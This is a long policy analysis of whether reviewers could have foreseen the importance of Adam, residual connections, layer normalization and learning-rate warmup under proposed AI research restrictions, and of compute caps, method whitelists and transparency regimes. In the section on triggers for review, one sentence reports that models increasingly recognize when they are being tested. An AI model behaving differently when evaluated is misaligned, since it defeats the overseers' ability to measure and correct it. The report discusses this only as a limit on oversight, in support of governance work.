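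In exact arithmetic the drift would be harmless, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. But developers usually store these scores in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. If two tokens have scores of 1 and 0, the first has a probability of 73%. If both scores drift up by 1,000, the format stores 1,001 and 1,000 as the same number, and the probability becomes 50%.

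Chen and colleagues confirmed this in models with 28 million parameters. Runs that used the 16-bit format in the last layer failed, while runs with 32-bit numbers there stayed stable with all five random starts. Using SGD with momentum for the last layer alone also prevented the failure. Separately, they found that giving RMSNorm its learned scale greatly reduced sudden, temporary jumps in the loss in five matched pairs of runs. They caution that results from unusually high learning rates may not fully carry over to larger models in normal training.

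The evidence on training length is mixed. Wortsman and colleagues found that halving or doubling the number of steps barely changed learning-rate sensitivity. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports that the values inside a model, especially the attention scores, change much more with the amount of training data than with model size. Its formula lowers the best learning rate to about 45% of its previous value when the data grow tenfold, but only to 60% when the model does. A reviewer should probably vary both the amount of data and the model size. Sequence length may matter too. *Dense Local Dependencies Induce Attention-Logit Explosion and Training Instability* (2025) found that, with sequences of 32,000 tokens, attention scores could grow much faster in the largest of its GPT-2 models than in the smallest.

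A high learning rate is also less likely to expose faults that come from depth. The amplification that Xie and colleagues saw in hyper-connections and the outliers that Motif Technologies found both built up from layer to layer, so a shallow model might show neither at any learning rate. A reviewer testing a change to residual connections would probably learn more from narrow models with many layers, which take little compute to train, than from wide models with few.

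## Classifying the four papers on the evidence of their own day

In December 2014 a reviewer could not have asked for a scaling ladder for the Adam paper, because researchers had not yet fitted the loss curves needed to interpret one. The reviewer would have had the paper, the earlier literature and perhaps time for a few small experiments. No official body has classified any of the four papers, so the classifications below are this report's own. They come from applying both versions of MIRI's rule to each paper, and a careful reader could dispute several of them.

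Rules from 2025 have to be read generously to apply to papers from 2014 to 2017. No general-purpose AI system existed then, and the November wording restricts only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), so a literal reading would have let almost everything through. The reference to frontier models in the book's *Article VIII* has a similar problem. It seems fairer to read both phrases as covering the most capable neural networks of the day and whatever might plausibly develop from them. The reviewer also has to ignore the transformer, which appeared in June 2017, the same month as the warmup paper.

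### Four papers and four tests

One test uses the book's wording, and another uses the November 2025 wording. A third is whether the researchers' stated purpose pointed toward larger or more general systems. The last is how large a gain they measured in experiments that a laboratory could afford at the time.

| Paper | Restricted under the book's wording? | Restricted under the November wording? | Did the stated purpose point to scale or generality? | Measured gain |
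|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, December 2014 | Yes | No | Yes: problems with much data or many parameters | Small, with ties on some tasks |
| Residual connections, December 2015 | Yes | Arguable | Yes: much deeper networks | None at 18 layers, 3.5 points of accuracy at 34 |
| Layer normalization, July 2016 | Yes | Probably not | Weakly: faster training, mainly of recurrent networks | Up to about twofold in speed |
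| Warmup, June 2017 | Yes, under two categories | No | Yes: much larger batches | Large in time, none in compute |

A "yes" under either wording does not settle whether the paper could appear, since officials would still have to choose between Controlled and Banned.

Adam easily fits the book's wording, which sets no minimum gain, because it learned at least as fast as its rivals in most of the experiments. Under the November wording, the reviewer would have had to predict a significant increase in capability or a dramatic saving in compute, and Adam's ties with SGD and AdaGrad gave little reason to predict either. Its stated purpose gave more reason, since Kingma and Ba repeated in their conclusion that they had aimed the method at large datasets and high-dimensional problems. They also described their test models as large, though one had about 1.8 million parameters and Microsoft AI's 2026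 model has more than 500,000 times as many.

Only the classification of residual connections is open to real dispute. In favor of restriction, the winning combination of networks had a top-5 error of 3.57%, a quarter lower than the 4.82% of the best earlier combination in the paper's comparison, and Kaiming He and colleagues called the residual principle "generic". Against restriction, every experiment used images, so the exemption for specific applications might apply, and labeling photographs more accurately falls far short of superintelligent performance.

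Residual connections made the 34-layer network more accurate, but most of its saving in compute over VGG came from a leaner layout that had nothing to do with them. The residual network needed 3.6 billion multiply-adds per picture and had an error of 25.03%, against 15.3 billion and 28.07% for the 16-layer version of VGG. A reviewer could easily have credited the connections with this fourfold saving, but the plain 34-layer network also needed only 3.6 billion, and its error of 28.54% was close to VGG's. Nobody could have turned the improvement in accuracy into a compute-equivalent gain from the paper's evidence, because making the plain network deeper made it worse. A cautious reviewer would probably have restricted the paper for its accuracy alone, while a literal-minded one would probably have passed it.

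Layer normalization clearly falls under the book's wording, since its inventors' main claim was that it shortens training. The November wording is harder to apply, because a gain of just under two may or may not count as dramatic. The paper's conclusion would have reassured most reviewers. Ba and colleagues wrote that recurrent networks benefited most, especially with long sequences and small batches, and they thought the method needed more research before it would work well in image networks.

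The warmup paper is the clearest case under the book's wording. Besides its clause on efficiency, that version restricts all "distributed or decentralized training methods", however small their benefit, and methods optimized for widely available hardware. Goyal and colleagues ran their distributed training method on commodity hardware over standard Ethernet, so a reviewer could have classified the paper from its abstract. The November version covers distributed methods only if they would help developers get around monitoring or the compute thresholds, and training an image classifier on a company's own servers would do neither.

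Goyal and colleagues said they wanted to train on "billions of images per day", and their method reached that rate, since 90 passes through 1.28 million images in an hour is about 2.8 billion images a day. The method saved time but no compute, so a reviewer who counted only FLOP would have cleared the paper, even though its ambitions for scale were the most explicit of the four.

### Other papers under the same rules

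A reviewer using the book's version would have restricted all four papers, and one using the November version would have restricted at most the one on residual connections. But the first reviewer would also have restricted highway networks, weight normalization, recurrent batch normalization and probably every optimizer that Kingma and Ba listed as related work. The authorities would therefore have learned almost nothing from that reviewer's decisions about which papers mattered.

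Under the November wording, a reviewer might have singled out the batch normalization paper, from February 2015, as "dramatically" reducing compute. It reported the same accuracy in 14 times fewer steps, the largest measured saving among the normalization papers. Developers of language models mostly chose layer normalization and RMSNorm instead, so in hindsight the reviewer would have picked the wrong normalization method.

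Restricting the batch normalization paper might still have delayed two of the four techniques. Kaiming He and colleagues applied batch normalization after every convolution in their residual networks, and Ba and colleagues described layer normalization as a transposed version of it. That is a reason to restrict anything with a very large gain, even if nobody can say where it will lead, but it is no reason to think the reviewer would have foreseen the result.

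### Signs that a reviewer could have noticed

The most promising sign in a technique is that it removes a limit on something developers want to increase, and perhaps a good reviewer would have given this more weight than the size of the gains. Residual connections did this for depth, since plain networks in the 2015 experiments became less accurate beyond a certain number of layers. Warmup helped do the same for batch size. Goyal and colleagues mention an earlier attempt with the same scaling rule in which the error rose by 1% when the batch grew from 128 to 1,024 images, whereas they reached 8,192 with no loss of accuracy. Layer normalization works with a batch of one example, which batch normalization can't do. Adam fits least well, because SGD could already train every model in the 2014 paper.

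People also tend to adopt a method quickly when it seems to work everywhere and takes little effort or extra computation to try. Ba and colleagues reported that layer normalization improved results on tasks as different as answering questions and generating handwriting, and residual networks took first place in five tracks of the 2015 contests. A residual connection usually needs no parameters of its own, and warmup changes only the learning-rate schedule. Layer normalization caused no significant slowdown in a recurrent network with a 2,400-value state, given the right memory software.

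These signs were arguably visible at the time. Each paper shows at least two of them and includes a remark about scale or generality. The residual network paper's experiments also show the benefit growing with depth, so anyone who already believed that deeper networks would be more capable could quickly have concluded that residual connections would contribute to that.

One argument that this is hindsight is that the list consists of features that four successful papers share, and many unsuccessful papers may share them too. Machine learning abstracts routinely mention large problems, and a reader notices this in the Adam paper because of what happened later.

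Kingma and Ba's own paper contains a useful control. They presented a second optimizer, AdaMax, which replaces Adam's average of squared gradients with a slowly fading maximum:

$$u_t = \max(\beta_2 u_{t-1},\ |g_t|)$$

AdaMax divides the averaged gradient by *u* instead of the square root of *v*. It is as short as Adam, needs no correction for *u* starting at zero and has a simpler limit on its step size, which never exceeds the learning rate. Kingma and Ba called it surprisingly simple and stable. A reviewer working from the signs above would have had little reason to treat the two differently, yet only Adam became the standard for large language models.

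The papers are also hard to classify because the limit a paper removed often differed from the one that later made it important. Ba and colleagues solved a problem in recurrent networks, but layer normalization became standard in the transformer, which replaced those networks. Adam's advantage over SGD is largest when developers train language models with big batches, but nobody was training transformers when Adam appeared in 2014.

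The answer therefore seems to differ between the papers. Depth and batch size stayed important for much the same reasons that Kaiming He's and Goyal's groups gave, and a good reviewer could have noticed those reasons at the time. The case that a technique's importance was clear only in hindsight is much stronger for Adam and layer normalization, because their later importance depended heavily on an architecture that did not exist yet.

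### How many papers looked just as promising

Even a reliable sign is of limited use if hundreds of other papers show it. By 2021, the literature already listed hundreds of optimizers for deep learning. In *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2021), Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig tested fifteen popular ones in more than 50,000 runs and found that none of the newer methods consistently beat Adam. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and colleagues used one shared setup to test many of the changes to the transformer that researchers had proposed since 2017, and found that most did not meaningfully improve performance.

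Both studies are now old, and Muon has since become a serious rival to Adam, but the general picture has held up. Ranganath's 2026 survey covers Lion, Sophia, LOMO, GaLore, Adam-mini and several other optimizers, and AdamW is still the default baseline for nearly all of them. Ranganath also explains why the papers introducing these optimizers are a poor guide. Their experiments differ in model size, amount of data, batch size, learning-rate schedule, numerical precision, hardware and tuning effort. A reported gain may therefore come from a better optimizer, a badly tuned baseline, a favorable small scale or faster software, and a reader often cannot tell which.

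An illustration shows what this means for a reviewer. Suppose that 1,000 papers on training methods arrive and 5 of them will turn out to be foundational. The reviewer flags 80% of those 5, and also flags 10% of the other 995 by mistake. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 5}{0.8 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 995} = \frac{4}{103.5} \approx 3.9\%$$

So the reviewer flags about 104 papers, of which 4 are foundational, and misses a fifth foundational paper. The reviewer in this example is fairly good, but ordinary papers outnumber foundational ones by 199 to 1, so even a small error rate produces far more wrong flags than correct ones.

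| Kind of review | Foundational papers flagged | Other papers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything foundational and 90% of the rest | 5 | 896 | 0.6% |
| The illustration: 80% and 10% | 4 | 100 | 3.9% |
| 80% and 1% | 4 | 10 | 29% |
| 80% and 0.4% | 4 | 4 | 50% |

The top row shows roughly what would happen if the book's wording covered nine papers in ten. The reviewer in the bottom row is right about half of the papers they flag as important, but only by ruling out 99.6% of ordinary papers while still catching most of the important ones.

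Five in a thousand is a guess, and it may be too high. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, received 9,122 submissions in 2021. At five in a thousand, about 46 of them would be foundational, which seems like a lot for one conference in one year. If the true rate were one in a thousand, fewer than 1% of the flags in the illustration would be correct.

A second reviewer would help. If both were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, and only papers flagged by both counted, about 13 would remain, roughly a quarter of them foundational. But the pair would catch only about 3 of the 5 foundational papers, and two experts who read the same abstract with the same assumptions would probably make many of the same mistakes.

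### How well experts foresee importance

The 80% in the illustration is probably optimistic. Some of the best evidence comes from NeurIPS, whose organizers have twice tested their own reviewers. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the conference's program, had two separate committees judge the same 166 papers, and each committee accepted only about half of what the other accepted. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) looked up how often the papers from that year had been cited.

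For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between the reviewers' scores and later citations was 0.05, with a standard error of about the same size, so there was no detectable relationship between the two. Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 rejected papers and found that those with higher scores did tend to get more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

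This evidence has limits. The accepted papers had all passed the same filter, so their scores varied less, which weakens any correlation. The reviewers were rating quality, not trying to forecast influence. Citations also miss some kinds of influence, such as adoption by companies. But a research regime needs the kind of judgment that failed, because it has to pick out a few exceptional papers from many good ones.

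The finding on poor papers suggests a possible shortcut. If reviewers could discard the weaker half of the 1,000 papers without losing any important ones, the share of correct flags in the illustration would nearly double, to about 7.5%. The risk is that some important work never reaches formal review, as happened with layer normalization and RMSProp.

Cortes and Lawrence also estimated that, after allowing for some reviewers being harsher than others, about half of the variation in scores reflected opinions that the other reviewers did not share. They warn against treating consistency as the goal, because two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. The book's wording has a similar weakness.

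The organizers of the 2021 conference repeated the test on a larger scale. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes two committees that judged the same 882 papers. About half of the accepted list would again have changed with a different committee. The committees agreed much less on which papers to highlight as talks or "spotlights". One chose 29 and the other 25, with only 3 in common, which was 8% better than picking at random by the measure used in the paper.

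The conference also had reviewers flag papers that raised ethical concerns, which is perhaps the closest thing in machine learning to the job MIRI has in mind. One committee flagged 23 of the 882 papers and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only 3. Chance alone would have given an overlap of about 0.6, so the flags were not random, but most depended on who happened to read the paper. Beygelzimer and colleagues point to reviewers' uncertainty about what they should flag. A regime that asked its staff to find "significant" advances without defining the word could expect similar disagreement.

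Asking the researchers would not solve the problem. In a survey at the same conference, the typical author estimated about a 70% chance of acceptance, when the true rate was about 26%. Co-authors ranking their joint papers by scientific contribution disagreed about a third of the time.

In a more recent test from AI safety research, *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience to score 135 safety research proposals, all written by an AI model. They wanted to know whether AI could judge such proposals, so they first needed to measure how often people agreed with one another. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

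After discussion in pairs, overall agreement was 49%, no better than before. It rose to 68% only when researchers reported strong confidence after discussion, which happened in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. On the remaining 92 pairs, they estimate human agreement at 77%, and the best AI model they tested reached 60%. The 77% therefore applies only to preselected clear cases, and a review body would have to rule on unclear ones too.

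These results bear only indirectly on the four papers. The benchmark is small, and its proposals had no experimental results and concerned safety research rather than methods that make AI more capable. Each researcher was scheduled to spend about ten minutes on a proposal, including the discussion. Most importantly, Baig and colleagues measured agreement with other people's preferences, so nobody knows which proposals would have worked.

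*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured outcomes instead. It gave AI models and 24 human experts the same eight AI research problems. The person or model chose the experiments, and a separate AI agent ran them on a single H100 chip with a 40-hour limit. The best model, Opus 5.5, was about 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each problem (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems to be easy to check and to give quick feedback.

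Forty hours on one H100 is about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP by MIRI's estimate of what such chips can do, roughly the size of a modest scaling ladder. AI models may already be good at helping a reviewer design and interpret one, but that does not make them good at predicting results at sizes nobody has tested, and the evidence on prediction is less encouraging. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), researchers gave six language models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their research proposals with papers from 2026. The models chose the same tasks and methods as human researchers but rarely proposed the specific approaches that people went on to pursue.

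A review regime might have wanted to use AI this way, to find out whether somebody else was about to publish the same idea. On this evidence, a model's failure to come up with a technique would be a poor guide to whether human researchers were close to it.

### The graphite measurement of 1940

Physicists once made a similar decision with much more confidence. At Columbia University in 1940, Enrico Fermi and his colleagues measured how readily graphite absorbs neutrons. Out of context, this was a routine property of the material in pencils. The physicist Leo Szilard urged Fermi to keep the result secret. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed not to publish it.

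Szilard understood why the number mattered because he already knew what it was for. Splitting a uranium nucleus releases two or three neutrons, and a chain reaction continues only if, on average, at least one of them splits another nucleus. In natural uranium the neutrons have to be slow for this to work. Graphite slows them down, but if it also absorbed too many of them, a reactor made of graphite and natural uranium would be impossible. The measurement suggested that graphite absorbed few enough for such a reactor to work, and a large country could obtain both materials in bulk.

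In Germany, Walther Bothe measured the same quantity soon afterward and found that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his sample contained impurities. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much the mistake cost Germany, but Fermi's figure would have given its physicists a strong reason to check Bothe's.

A reviewer of the Adam paper had nothing like Szilard's calculation. In 2014, no theory connected how fast a small network learned to recognize digits with what a network half a million times larger could do. Szilard also knew what danger he feared, and only a small community of physicists had to cooperate. Machine learning in 2014 was an open field with many possible uses, most of them harmless.

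Reviewers today have part of such a theory. Using loss curves fitted since 2020, they can convert a measured improvement in loss into an amount of compute. But the curves describe only runs that succeed, so reviewers still cannot use them to identify which small and apparently useless trick will keep a much larger run from failing.

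## What a regime can do when significance cannot be judged

A reviewer who cannot tell whether a technique will matter must still decide how to handle the paper. Officials could withhold it, or allow publication and review it again once developers use the technique. They could also leave papers unrestricted and control training runs, by approving methods or limiting compute. Or they could require frontier research to be done openly.

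| Option | What officials control | Effect on the four techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or withhold | research and publication | the papers disappear, but close relatives stay public |
| Allow, monitor and review again | the decision to reopen a case | all four spread before the second review |
| Approved methods only | methods used in runs above 10^22 FLOP | all four appear in print, and GPT-3 needs every one on the list |
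| Compute cap of 10^24 FLOP | the size of runs | none, up to and including GPT-3 |
| Visible research | secrecy | close to what actually happened |

### Withholding the paper

The best argument for withholding a paper is that officials can release it later but cannot recall it once it is published. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a MIRI researcher, lists ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how reversible each is. Barnett considers tampering with chip monitoring reversible but continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. That seems to favor holding doubtful papers for a while and releasing the harmless ones.

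The four techniques show the problem with holding back publication for a fixed period. The paper that introduced residual connections showed their value, but layer normalization took eleven months to reach the transformer, and warmup took eighteen to become a systematic method. Adam had been public for two and a half years when the transformer appeared. A six-month hold would have expired before the evidence on those three arrived, and a three-year hold would have prevented that evidence, because it came from other people using the published techniques.

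Close relatives of the techniques, such as highway networks, were also public already, so withholding these papers would not have stopped the ideas.

Banning the research as well as the paper would be hard to enforce. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a follow-up by the first author of MIRI's draft agreement, cites an estimate that about half of the innovations in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 chips, or around 10^21 FLOP, to develop. By MIRI's figures, eight H100s could do that much work in a day and a half. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

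A ban could still discourage people from doing research. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut the effort going into frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If it is roughly right, a broad ban would slow progress mainly by reducing the number of people looking for new methods. It would then matter much less whether reviewers could pick out the important papers, but the ban would also cover a lot of harmless work.

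Restrictions on these techniques could hold back medical imaging. *Deep-Learning Estimation of Absorbed Dose for Nuclear Medicine Diagnostics* (Melodia, 2018) used a network with residual connections to estimate how much radiation a patient's tissues absorb from a radioactive cancer drug. The quick standard method treats the body as uniform, so it is least accurate where bone, lung and soft tissue meet. A full physical simulation is accurate but takes too much computation for routine use. The network learned to predict from the local tissue density how the dose would spread. On patient data not used in training, it scored 0.86 on a measure of overlap with the simulated results, where 1 is a perfect match.

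MIRI's exemption for specific applications would protect Melodia's project but not the general method it relies on. If officials had put residual connections in the Banned category in December 2015, nobody could have lawfully taught or published them. Medical researchers would have had to use highway networks or shallower designs, even if their own applications were exempt.

### Allowing it and looking again

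MIRI's Controlled category already allows a less restrictive approach, in which governments would monitor work on the technique, let the paper be published, and reopen the case when large training runs adopted the method.

This requires a trigger, and a fixed compute threshold would have failed. The larger original transformer combined all four techniques, but Sanderson and colleagues put its training compute at 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, about a four-hundredth of the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft begins to require approval. A threshold based on compute relative to competing models would also have failed, since the transformer matched a group of older models that had used about 50 times as much compute.

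Counting a technique's users would probably work better as a trigger for review than counting FLOP. Within nineteen months of the Adam paper, Ba and colleagues were using Adam in most of their experiments on layer normalization, which a reviewer could have seen from their published text. Another possible trigger is an unexplained rise in ability. Scher suggests having outside evaluators test AI models regularly, because under an agreement that limits both compute and research, a clear improvement would mean that one of the limits was failing. He warns that such tests can only prompt an investigation, partly because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested.

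Whatever triggers the second review, it comes after the technique is public. Officials could then restrict follow-up research or keep the method out of the runs they monitor. Keeping it out of those runs is more useful for an enabling technique, and it requires a list of approved methods.

### Approving methods for large runs

An enabling technique matters mainly in large training runs, and those runs need many chips, which governments can find. A whitelist of methods allowed in large runs therefore covers the technique where it matters, and officials do not have to know in advance which papers are important. They only have to recognize that a method is new, which an inspector can usually tell from the training code.

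Scher considers this check one of the most valuable available. A secret project could develop a better optimizer on a few hidden chips, but it would then want to use the optimizer on a large cluster, where inspectors would see it. The check would not catch projects that stay on hidden chips. In about seven months, sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft allows outside monitored facilities, could perform as many operations as GPT-3's training required, although a model of that size would probably not fit in their memory.

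Warmup would have been awkward to list, because it only changes the learning rate, a setting that every training run needs. A list that named optimizers but not their settings would have allowed warmup without approval, while one that also fixed the settings would have required approval for every change to the schedule, including many that developers make to rescue a failing run.

Adam would have been easier to add to a whitelist, but refusing to add it would probably not have been worthwhile. If RMSProp with momentum had already been on the list, developers could have used that nearly identical method and lost only Adam's correction for the first training steps. A whitelist restricts developers only if officials treat similar methods alike, so officials still have to judge how similar two methods are.

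### The dispute over a compute cap

A cap on training compute would not restrict any of the papers. MIRI's proposed limit would not have prevented the use of the four techniques either, because GPT-3 used all four and took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, less than a third of that limit. Governments would have needed a cap below 2 × 10^19 FLOP to make the techniques irrelevant to the transformer.

MIRI argues that a cap would also weaken every year. Scher and colleagues start from the estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year, so the size of cluster that governments must monitor would have to fall at the same rate. A limit of 16 chips would drop to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. They already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to find. They also worry about advances on the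 scale of the transformer, which could arrive with little warning, and about other approaches to AI that might need far less compute.

Barnett estimates that required compute falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At the lower rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. At the higher rate, that drop would take under fourteen months. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

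Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, replies in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that much of the measured progress depended on growing compute. Building on experiments by Gundlach's group, it estimates that training efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, or about 3.5-fold a year, if compute grows as it actually did in training runs. If compute stays at 10^18 FLOP, the gain is only 155-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. At the slower rate, the cap would take more than seven years to erode a hundredfold, instead of under four.

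Forethought concludes that a firm cap on compute would work better than MIRI estimated, which reduces the need to ban and monitor research. It also argues that restricting research while compute keeps growing would work badly, because larger runs make scale-dependent techniques easier to notice. If nobody had discovered the transformer, a badly built one in 2026 might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, and anyone who tried it would still see the difference.

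Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the transformer, and without it the yearly rate at fixed compute would be much lower. The reply therefore makes small improvements look less dangerous under a cap, but it leaves MIRI's worry about sudden advances largely intact. The evidence fits MIRI's November wording, which restricts only large gains, better than it fits the book's wording.

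The 155-fold estimate applies at 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the proposed cap, and Forethought acknowledges that the rate would differ at another level. The estimate also covers only how well models predict text after their main training phase. Later training, such as rewarding a model for solving problems correctly, has produced large gains that nobody has measured in the same way. Forethought thinks those gains probably depend on scale too, but it has no conclusive evidence.

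Sanderson and colleagues reach a conclusion closer to MIRI's. They argue that hardware limits would slow progress without stopping it, and that governments also need ways to understand and perhaps guide research on algorithms. They compare DeepSeek-V3, which took about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, with a Llama model that took 30.8 million on better chips and performed about the same or worse. Other differences between the two models could explain part of the gap, and some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

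### Enabling techniques under a cap

Enabling techniques probably favor Forethought's side of the argument. If governments can hold training runs below 10^24 FLOP, a method that only makes larger runs possible has no immediate use. Layer normalization, which Sanderson's group classes as helping about equally at every size, would weaken a cap more. Its measured gains of 1.4x and 1.8x equal roughly four to seven months of progress at a rate of threefold per year.

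If a regime suppressed an enabling technique, developers would have strong reasons to rediscover it as compute grew. Kaiming He's group developed residual connections because deeper networks were failing, and DeepSeek's researchers constrained hyper-connections after seeing signals grow out of control in a large model. Developers of the largest models meet these failures first and know what they need to fix, so a restriction would be least effective against the developers it was meant to slow.

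This is a serious problem for the AI Futures Project's Plan A. By Forethought's description, the plan would let the largest runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought's figures from the experiments by Gundlach's group imply that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM slightly more than doubled with each tenfold increase in compute. If a new technique gave a twofold gain at 10^26 FLOP and scaled the same way, it would give a gain of about 200-fold at 10^32. Officials would have to keep people from noticing it for nine years while its value kept rising.

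One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested reversing the emphasis by heavily limiting compute and letting research on algorithms continue. The commenter thought this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another objected that researchers who could still publish freely would probably find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which limits on data centers could not contain. Neither offered a calculation, and they disagreed mostly about how likely such an algorithm is.

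The argument that a cap makes enabling techniques harmless has a limit, though. The proposed cap is about 40,000 times the compute used to train the original transformer, and that increase was more than enough for warmup, Adam and layer normalization to become important. A reviewer would have to know that a technique matters only above 10^24 FLOP, which is hard to learn without a training run that large. Published enabling techniques would also be ready for use on the day a cap ended.

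### Making frontier research visible

The four techniques became public soon after their inventors developed them, so the field of 2014 to 2017 already resembled Plan A's version of openness. Nobody raised an alarm, and more visibility probably would not have changed this. Transparency helps people find out sooner that a minor detail has become essential, but it does not help a reviewer predict that it will.

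Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to Plan A, public users would have the same access to frontier research as company employees, including the right to buy compute and run experiments on partly trained models. They could see loss curves as runs progressed. A failed run without warmup and the successful run that followed would both be on the public record.

The plan protects model weights by capping the data that can leave a research site at about one megabyte per second. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at around one terabyte, which would take almost twelve days to send at that speed. The code for a new optimizer might fill ten kilobytes, which would take a hundredth of a second. The plan therefore releases methods almost at once. A middle option would keep researchers and chips behind a security boundary and publish redacted reports, but the planners guess,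 very roughly, that 47% of algorithmic progress would still leak, compared with 67% under full openness.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that outsiders could then debate a risky line of research as it appeared, instead of waiting for a regulator to meet the company and recognize the danger. They could also notice if a regulator treated two companies differently for similar work. A public debate about the four techniques would probably have reached the same conclusions as the reviewers. Early objections seem much more likely to work against a technique with a danger that experts already watch for, such as making a model's reasoning unreadable.

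Openness also spreads progress. A critic in the discussion of Plan A pointed out that Google published the transformer, which OpenAI and Anthropic then built on. A Plan A author replied that restrictions on publishing would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and the companies' safety arguments. Both points seem right, though they support opposite policies. Sharing methods helped researchers combine the four techniques within three years, while secrecy would leave the companies as the main judges of their own work.

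### Research that nobody publishes

Much frontier research now stays inside companies, so a body that reviewed only papers would never see it. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described how little an outside evaluator can learn. METR had to link each question to a specific safety risk in advance, so it could not make open requests such as "describe your training process in detail". Company lawyers and communications staff looked at the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the information it had received.

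An evaluator working that way might find out whether a company used Muon, because it would know to ask, but it probably would not learn of an unnamed change to the learning-rate schedule. According to the same essay, full transparency would remove this difficulty but would force companies to give up extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States to give up much of its lead over China.

Scher proposes more intrusive tools that don't require publication. High-risk companies would register research plans in advance, submit results before publishing them and let an AI system screen all their code. The system would report only possible violations, such as a novel training algorithm, and keep other details from inspectors. Human auditors could work at the company full time, as US nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. Scher concedes that the downstream effects of research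 are difficult to predict, so registration would mainly prevent accidental violations. Like a whitelist, the screening would have the advantage of looking for novelty and leaving the question of importance until later.

Rules for human researchers will also cover less of the work over time. Kokotajlo noted that AI systems already write large amounts of code at Anthropic and OpenAI. Barnett expects restrictions on people to become far less effective once AI can do the research. Officials can interview a few thousand specialists, but nobody can count the copies of an AI system. One advantage, according to Scher, is that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

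A cap on compute would also do less if AI made research more productive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the progress of AI capability *F* from 0, where AI has automated coding, to 1, where it surpasses the best human experts in every scientific field:

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \theta\, e^{\rho F} \sqrt{xK}$$

*K* is the world's AI compute, *x* is the share spent on capability research, and θ sets the overall speed. ρ makes research ten times as fast at the end as at the start for the same compute. Speed grows with the square root of compute, so four times the compute doubles it. This is close to Kokotajlo's guess that ten times the compute makes research about three times as fast.

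With compute doubling every six months, the model takes about 18 months to get from 0 to 1, and only three of those months to cover the second half. With compute frozen at its starting level, it takes about 32 months, so a freeze would delay the result by a little over a year. However, the model assumes that capability can keep rising without larger runs, which Forethought's argument gives reason to doubt. The calculation is best read as a reason to impose a cap before AI can do most of the research.

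### Muon and constrained hyper-connections today

A reviewer considering Muon in December 2026 would find it already established, because developers train some of the largest open models with it. Withholding papers about it would achieve almost nothing, and a ban on its use would have to cover related optimizers such as SOAP and Shampoo. Muon has already met the condition for a second review, which is adoption in large training runs.

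A regime with a compute cap could lower the cap to offset a more efficient technique. If Muon gives a 1.9-fold gain, a run of 10^24 FLOP with Muon is equivalent to one of 1.9 × 10^24 with AdamW, and lowering the cap from 10^24 to about 5 × 10^23 would cancel the difference. At MIRI's threefold yearly rate, that gain equals seven months of progress. If the gain is 1.15-fold, it equals about six weeks, and changing the cap would hardly be worth a negotiation. MIRI's draft allows governments to change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect, so they could wait for better measurements.

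The whitelist should probably include Muon. Refusing it would send developers back to AdamW, a known method that needs at most about twice as much compute, and models trained with Muon would adapt less well to new data. The listing should also name the weight decay that Moonshot AI added, because without it the weights grew out of control in longer runs.

Constrained hyper-connections are a harder case and resemble warmup in 2015. Experiments on small models would give a reviewer little reason to worry. Researchers found the serious faults in large models, including one fault in Motif Technologies' run of about 10^24 FLOP.

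Withholding the constrained version would make little sense, because the unconstrained idea has been public since 2024 and DeepSeek has described the fix. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow the method in training runs up to about the size of Motif's and block it in larger ones, where it might matter most. A reviewer could choose either response without deciding how important the method is.

Officials using the whitelist must also decide exactly what to approve. Motif repaired its model by changing one setting of the original design during training. If officials approve only the original, a developer who makes the same repair is using an unlisted method. They would do better to approve the design with a range of settings and require developers to report how much the streams amplify signals, which DeepSeek's researchers have already measured.

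The design belongs in the Controlled category for now. The case should be reopened if a large model trains with constrained hyper-connections but fails to train with ordinary residual connections. Inspectors could ask for this comparison at 10^23 FLOP, which the draft permits with approval. They should ask for runs of each design from several random initializations, because a single failure could be chance.
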